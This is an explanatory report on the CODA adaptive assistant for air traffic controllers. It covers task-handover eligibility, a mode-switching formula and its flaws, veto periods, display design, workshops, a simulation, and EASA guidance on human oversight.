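A controller's most important job is separation, which means keeping aircraft a safe distance apart. CODA may not take any part of it. A task is eligible only if it meets all five of these conditions:

- It doesn't create, change or replace an instruction that concerns separation or safety.
- It has no direct and immediate effect on the distance between aircraft.
- Its duration and consequences are limited.
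- The controller can see it, interrupt it, reverse it and recover from it.
- The traffic, coordination and radio situation doesn't make the handover ambiguous.

Eligible tasks can include changing an aircraft's transponder code, assigning a standard arrival route, giving routine weather information, and preparing to pass a flight to the next sector. Emergencies, holding instructions, and detecting or resolving conflicts between aircraft always stay with the controller. If the system identifies a possible conflict, CODA can't take any task for the flights involved.

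The same instruction can be eligible for handover or not, depending on its purpose. Slowing an aircraft to smooth the flow of traffic may be eligible, but slowing it to keep it away from another aircraft is not. CODA can't distinguish these cases without information about the controller's purpose, which she may not have shared with anyone. She might also be delaying a routine instruction so that she can still choose between different ways of ordering the aircraft. Veyrié and colleagues accept that CODA won't always have this information, and they expect the controller to refuse the handover or take the task back. Safety therefore depends partly on her veto, because the eligibility test will sometimes pass a task it should have stopped.

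When CODA "takes" a task, it manages the task on its side of the display, but it has no authority to issue separation instructions or to speak freely to pilots. Somebody still has to tell the pilot the new transponder code, and one controller might think a card in CODA's column means CODA is doing the task, while another might think CODA is keeping track of it for them.

### The switching rule

CODA's mode depends on traffic, the number of routine tasks waiting, and the controller's mental state. Sensor readings such as brain activity and heart rate provide estimates of her workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance. The software combines these estimates into a single level of support needed, with a measure of confidence in that level.

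Each of the three inputs gets a level of 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high) for the present, and another for the near future. The software combines the two levels into a weighted sum:

score = *w* × current level + (1 − *w*) × predicted level

A smaller *w* makes CODA react earlier, because it gives more weight to the prediction. If *T*, *L* and *M* are the scores for traffic, task load and mental state, the overall score is the largest of them:

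*S* = max(*T*, *L*, *M*)

When the mental-state data are missing or unreliable, the software leaves *M* out.

CODA then compares *S* with a set of thresholds. Entering a mode requires a higher score than staying in it, and the score has to remain past the threshold for a minimum time. Both safeguards are meant to prevent "chattering" between modes. Veyrié and colleagues don't specify the values, so the numbers here are invented, with *w* = 0.4.

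| Change of mode | Overall score | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Manual to Proactive-Light | 2.0 or more | 30 seconds |
| Proactive-Light to Proactive-Strong | 2.6 or more, with reliable mental-state data | 30 seconds |
| Proactive-Strong to Proactive-Light | 2.1 or less | 60 seconds |
| Proactive-Light to Manual | 1.5 or less | 60 seconds |

A busy half hour might then look like this:

| Time | *T* | *L* | *M* | *S* | Mode after the waiting time |
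|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Manual |
| 10:05 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.2 | Proactive-Light |
| 10:10 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Proactive-Strong |
| 10:20 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | Proactive-Strong |
| 10:25 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 | Proactive-Light |
| 10:35 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Manual |

At 10:05 traffic is still low, but the software predicts that it will soon be high, so *T* = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2. That is enough for CODA to start recommending handovers before the rush. At 10:20 the score has fallen to 2.4, which is too low to start Proactive-Strong but high enough to keep it going.

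Separate thresholds help only if a score can fall between them. With three levels and two time frames, each score has at most nine possible values. If the present and the future had equal weight, it could only be 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 3. If the thresholds were then 2.5 for moving up and 2 for moving down, no score could fall between them, and a score that alternated between 2 and 2.5 could keep changing the mode, slowed only by the waiting times.

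### When the sensor data are poor

Suppose a sensor comes loose just before 10:10 and the software's confidence in the mental-state estimate falls below the minimum. The overall score is still 3.0 because of the traffic, but CODA can't enter Proactive-Strong. It stays in Proactive-Light, so the controller has to approve every handover. This protects her authority, but she gets the most requests when she is busiest.

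The rule is harder to defend if the sensor fails later, when CODA is already in Proactive-Strong. CODA then drops to Proactive-Light without the usual wait. As written, the rule also moves CODA from Proactive-Light to Manual when the mental-state data become unavailable. But CODA doesn't need those data to move from Manual to Proactive-Light, so the heavy traffic would return it to Proactive-Light after 30 seconds. If the software kept applying the downward condition while the sensor was loose, CODA would cycle between the two modes and announce every change.

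This is probably a mistake in the rule, because Veyrié and colleagues also write that without reliable data CODA should stay in Manual or go no higher than Proactive-Light. Removing the sensor condition from the step down to Manual would fix it.

The rule also sets only the mode, not who handles the tasks CODA already holds. If they return to the controller when the mode drops, a loose sensor gives her extra work in the middle of a rush. If they stay with CODA, she could see "Manual" on the screen while CODA still holds several tasks.

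### When tiredness alone raises the score

According to Veyrié and colleagues, a poor mental state can support a move to a stronger mode only when traffic or task load is also high. The formula doesn't enforce this. Imagine a controller who is very tired during a quiet night shift:

*S* = max(1, 1, 3) = 3

If the sensors are reliable, CODA moves to Proactive-Light and then to Proactive-Strong, even though there is hardly any traffic. It would still take only eligible tasks, so it couldn't take over separation. But it would leave a drowsy controller with even less to do, which might make her less alert.

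A designer could close this gap with a second condition on every move upwards:

max(*T*, *L*) ≥ *d*

Here *d* is the lowest level of demand at which help makes sense. With *d* = 2, the tired controller in the example would stay in Manual, because the larger of her two demand scores is only 1. Her fatigue might still justify a break or a message to a supervisor, but the assistant wouldn't take over her routine tasks.

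The formula also allows heavy traffic to trigger Proactive-Strong too easily. The paper reserves this mode for high traffic combined with high task demand and reliable information about the controller, and in its example the controller also has little spare capacity. Under the formula, heavy traffic is enough as long as the mental-state data are reliable, even if those data show that she is rested and coping well. In each case, because the formula takes a maximum, any one condition can have the effect that the text describes for a combination.

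Taking the maximum can also miss combinations that matter. If traffic, task load and the need for support are all low but about to become medium, each scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6. The overall score is therefore also 1.6, and CODA stays in Manual even though all three are rising at once. The advantage of using the maximum is that changes are usually easy to explain, because the display can show which input scored highest.

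Veyrié and colleagues also describe two ways to check the rule. The first is a decision tree. The six levels can combine in 3⁶ = 729 ways, too many to review one by one, so the tree sorts them with at most four yes-or-no questions, giving no more than 2⁴ = 16 outcomes. A reviewer could then check whether any branch increases automation in a quiet sector. For the second, the researchers collected 215 judgements from project partners, students and expert controllers about whether automation should increase, decrease or stay the same in a given situation.

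The tree can produce a short reason for each change, such as high predicted traffic. But the system uses the threshold rule during operation, so a display that took its reasons from the tree could give the controller a plausible but wrong explanation. It would be safer to base the explanation on the threshold that the score crossed.

### How the display shows a change

On the CODA screen, each flight has a card with its tasks. One column holds the controller's cards and another holds CODA's, so when a task is reassigned, its card moves to the other column. A proposed handover appears between the columns until somebody decides on it. A timeline shows what is coming up, with lines marking when a task needs review or action.

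The screen also shows the current mode at all times, and a small triangle shows how much traffic, tasks and mental state are each driving the automation, now and in the near future. When something changes, a short notice appears, and the card's position remains as a record of the change. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had no such record on their main console. A controller who misses the notice can still find the card in CODA's column, and so can a colleague who takes over her desk.

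The designers built the notices around five questions. The messages in this table are invented for a handover in Proactive-Strong.

| Question | What the display provides | Possible message |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | The new mode, owner or proposal | "CODA is taking over a task." |
| Which flight or task? | The flight, the task, and its current and next owner | "Flight 482, new transponder code. From you to CODA." |
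| Why now? | The local reason | "High traffic expected." |
| What happens next? | The result if the controller does nothing | "CODA will start in 15 seconds." |
| What can I do? | The controls available | "Veto, or take back until CODA starts." |

CODA's list adds two items to the three questions that Wiener heard from pilots, namely which task is involved and what the person can do about it. The fourth answer is especially useful for mode awareness because it puts the meaning of silence in the current mode into the message, so the controller doesn't have to remember it.

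The notices don't explain how the prediction software works. The designers assume that a controller deciding whether to give up a task needs the reason for that particular change and its consequences, and can open a panel if she wants more. They haven't yet tested whether the notices help people understand a change or decide more quickly.

The biggest weakness is that the prototype shows all this on its own screen, while controllers do much of their work on the radar display. If a card moves while a controller is watching the radar, she may not notice, and the change is then silent for her. Veyrié and colleagues describe only visual signals, so there is no sound to make her look.

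They treat the separate screen as a compromise for research. In a working system, they would put the mode, the owner and the veto button on or near the radar display and keep the details elsewhere. But if CODA's information looked like everything else on the radar, controllers might not know that it came from the assistant, so it would need its own symbol or colour. Certifying changes to an operational display would also take more work.

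### What the controllers asked for

Seventeen people took part in the workshops at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. They included eight expert controllers, all ENAC instructors with more than 15 years of experience, and four researchers. In *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)*, Marsman, Lingam and colleagues also drew on interviews with operational experts to develop the project's strategies and display guidelines.

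| Workshop | Participants besides the researchers | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023, 3 hours | 4 expert controllers, 3 student controllers | Which routine jobs an assistant might take, and when it should keep out |
| July 2024, 2 hours | 2 expert controllers, 2 engineering students | The first interactive screens |
| October 2024, 2 hours | 2 expert controllers | The final prototype display |

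The two controllers at the last workshop rejected the five-second veto period as "much too short". They thought ten seconds would be better, and 15 better still. Controllers spend much of their time on the radio, and five seconds can pass while one of them gives an instruction and listens to the pilot repeat it. CODA can't distinguish a controller who agrees with a handover from one who hasn't seen the notice. A longer period makes it less likely that a controller will miss the notice, but it also delays relief.

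They also suggested that a controller should be able to take a task back at any time before CODA starts it. This gives her more time without delaying the help, as long as the task isn't due immediately. Veyrié and colleagues adopted the idea and used the term "commit point" for the moment when CODA starts a task. After that, taking the task back doesn't undo what CODA has already done. If a pilot has already received a new transponder code, for example, the controller has to correct it through the normal procedure.

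The same two controllers wanted to see about five or six minutes into the past and the future, because a change of mode would affect plans they were making five minutes ahead. They said a three-minute view would be uncomfortable. The view of the past would also help a controller who had been busy catch up on changes she had missed.

It would be hard for CODA to show a mode change several minutes ahead under the present rule. It changes mode after the score has stayed past a threshold for a while, so it would have to forecast the score to show a change five minutes early. Some forecasts would be wrong, so the display would also have to announce when an expected change had been cancelled.

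The controllers in the workshop wanted few details about their own mental state. A simple alert reading "FATIGUE" would be enough on the main display, as long as they could look up the rest when they chose. But they wanted to know more about CODA's work, and complained that they couldn't see what it was doing and that the task codes were unclear.

They also suggested two features that would help people besides the controller using the screen: a CODA symbol next to any flight data the assistant had changed, and an alert to the supervisor when a controller was overloaded or tired. They wanted proper training and only moderate use of the assistant, to keep their skills. They didn't want a system whose work they had to keep checking.

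The workshops are good evidence of problems that the designers had missed, but weak evidence about exact times. The requests for a 15-second veto and a five-minute preview came from two people, and each of the eight experts attended only one workshop. Instructors who volunteer to help design an assistant may like automation more than their colleagues do. A simulation could better test how long the veto should last. CODA would try to take some tasks that the controller needs to keep, and researchers would count how many she stops within five, ten or 15 seconds.

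### A countdown for uncrewed boats

Designers at the Dutch research organisation TNO have proposed a visible veto countdown for supervising a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. Van Tuijn and colleagues present it as part of a team design pattern, a reusable template for how people and automation divide roles and responsibilities. An interaction design pattern then sets out how people and automation exchange information and authority in a particular situation.

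The researchers first built two interfaces. In one, the automation proposed tasks and a person chose among them. In the other, the person set goals, and the automation carried out its own choice unless the person stepped in. Two naval experts tried both in a scenario that grew from low urgency to an acute threat, and neither interface was clearly better throughout. The researchers therefore combined the two and asked two more experts to evaluate the result.

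In the mixed pattern, the automation carries out routine manoeuvres by itself and tells the operator afterwards, but it needs approval for safety-critical actions. Before the mission, the team can decide which actions belong in which group and lock the most critical ones so that nobody can switch them to automatic during the mission. This working agreement about modes rules out some silent changes. Even so, van Tuijn and colleagues list mode confusion as one of the pattern's disadvantages, because operators may misunderstand who is in control when several modes are available.

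The system may carry out a "human-approved" action after explicit approval or when a visible veto countdown runs out. If the countdown runs out, nobody may have approved the action. For the most serious actions, the pattern can therefore work like CODA's Proactive-Strong, where silence counts as consent, although its label suggests something closer to Proactive-Light. An operator who trusts the label could let the countdown expire, believing that nothing would happen. The design is still a concept, and a separate name for each kind of approval would remove the ambiguity.

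The two projects also treat different tasks as routine. The naval pattern gives deconfliction (keeping the boats out of one another's way) as an example of a background manoeuvre that the automation can do alone, whereas in CODA, keeping aircraft apart is a task the automation may never do. A designer can reuse the countdown from one field in another, but has to decide again which tasks it should apply to.

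### Four controllers in a simulator

The workshops couldn't show how CODA would affect people at work. *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) presents results from a simulation in Madrid in March 2025. Four controllers used a realistic workstation and spoke by radio to people playing pilots. They handled traffic that rose steadily, traffic that fell, and traffic with two sudden peaks.

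For technical reasons, the prototype assigned whole flights rather than single tasks. At the lower level of autonomy, the controller had to approve each flight before it went to the AI. At the higher level, CODA assigned flights automatically and the controller could take them back. A yellow circle marked every flight the AI was managing.

| Measure | Result reported by Bonelli |
|---|---|
| Vigilance and situation awareness | Better |
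| Stress and fatigue | Lower |
| Mental workload | No significant change |
| Division of responsibilities and tasks | Relatively clear |
| Conflicts during peak traffic | Fewer |
| Operational efficiency | Slightly better |
| Traffic handled | No measurable change |

Bonelli's presentation gives the direction of these results but no averages or effect sizes, and four people are too few to establish much. If CODA had no effect and each controller was equally likely to do better or worse with it, the probability that all four would improve by chance would be (1/2)⁴, or about 6 percent. So even an improvement by all four would miss the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance if each controller counted as one observation.

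The workload finding is plausible. Bonelli attributes it partly to the time needed to learn the system and partly to having to monitor the flights the AI was managing. The Army aviators also seem to have kept watching tasks after handing them over. CODA (2025), the project's summary of its validation work, instead lists workload among the improvements. That summary also covers a workshop and a smaller simulation, which may explain the difference.

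The result most relevant to mode awareness is that responsibilities were relatively clear. But the researchers measured situation awareness with questionnaires, which have the same weakness as the self-ratings in the nuclear experiments. Bonelli lists no direct test, such as hiding the yellow circles and asking who was managing each flight. Bonelli also doesn't describe a comparison with a version that reassigned flights silently, so the benefits aren't evidence that the notices helped.

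The simulation also made ownership easier to follow than it would be in the 2026 design, because each flight had one owner and one mark. If CODA takes only the transponder change for a flight, the controller has to remember that the rest of the flight is still hers. But losing a whole flight is a bigger handover, and she has more to catch up on when she takes it back.

The preview that the controllers wanted depends on how well the software predicts their mental states. Its predictions of workload and fatigue agreed reasonably well with expectations, but its predictions of stress and vigilance were less accurate and changed too little over time. *A Cognitive Predictive Model of Air Traffic Controller’s Mental States* (2026) presents the psychological model that the project developed to make such predictions. If the model predicts a loss of vigilance too late, CODA can't give several minutes'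 notice of the resulting mode change. The sensors detected the controllers' current state more reliably, so CODA might detect the need for a change only when the change was already due.

### The European category for AI that reassigns tasks

EASA, the European aviation safety agency, has a category that describes assistants of this general kind. In its 2024 guidance, as summarised by Veyrié and colleagues, Level 2 covers AI that cooperates or collaborates with people under human oversight. Its sublevel 2B covers collaboration in which the AI can readjust its strategy and the allocation of tasks in real time, while the human and the AI keep communicating and share an understanding of the situation.

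The definition covers both single handovers and changes to the rule that governs them. A system that makes either kind of change without telling anyone fails the requirement to communicate and share a picture of the situation.

Veyrié and colleagues draw three requirements from the guidance. Developers should document how tasks are divided between the human and the AI, people should keep oversight, and users should get timely, easily understood information about the system's behaviour. CODA's eligibility conditions and switching rule serve as documentation, so the difference between the formula and the text matters. A safety reviewer who read only the text would believe that CODA never steps in solely because a controller is tired.

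The researchers describe CODA as an early exploration, not a mature Level 2B system. The columns and notices show the controller clearly what CODA is doing, but CODA has much less information about her plans. She can veto a handover or keep a flight in Manual, but she cannot tell CODA that she is delaying an instruction until another aircraft has passed. If she only vetoes the handover, CODA may propose it again a minute later.
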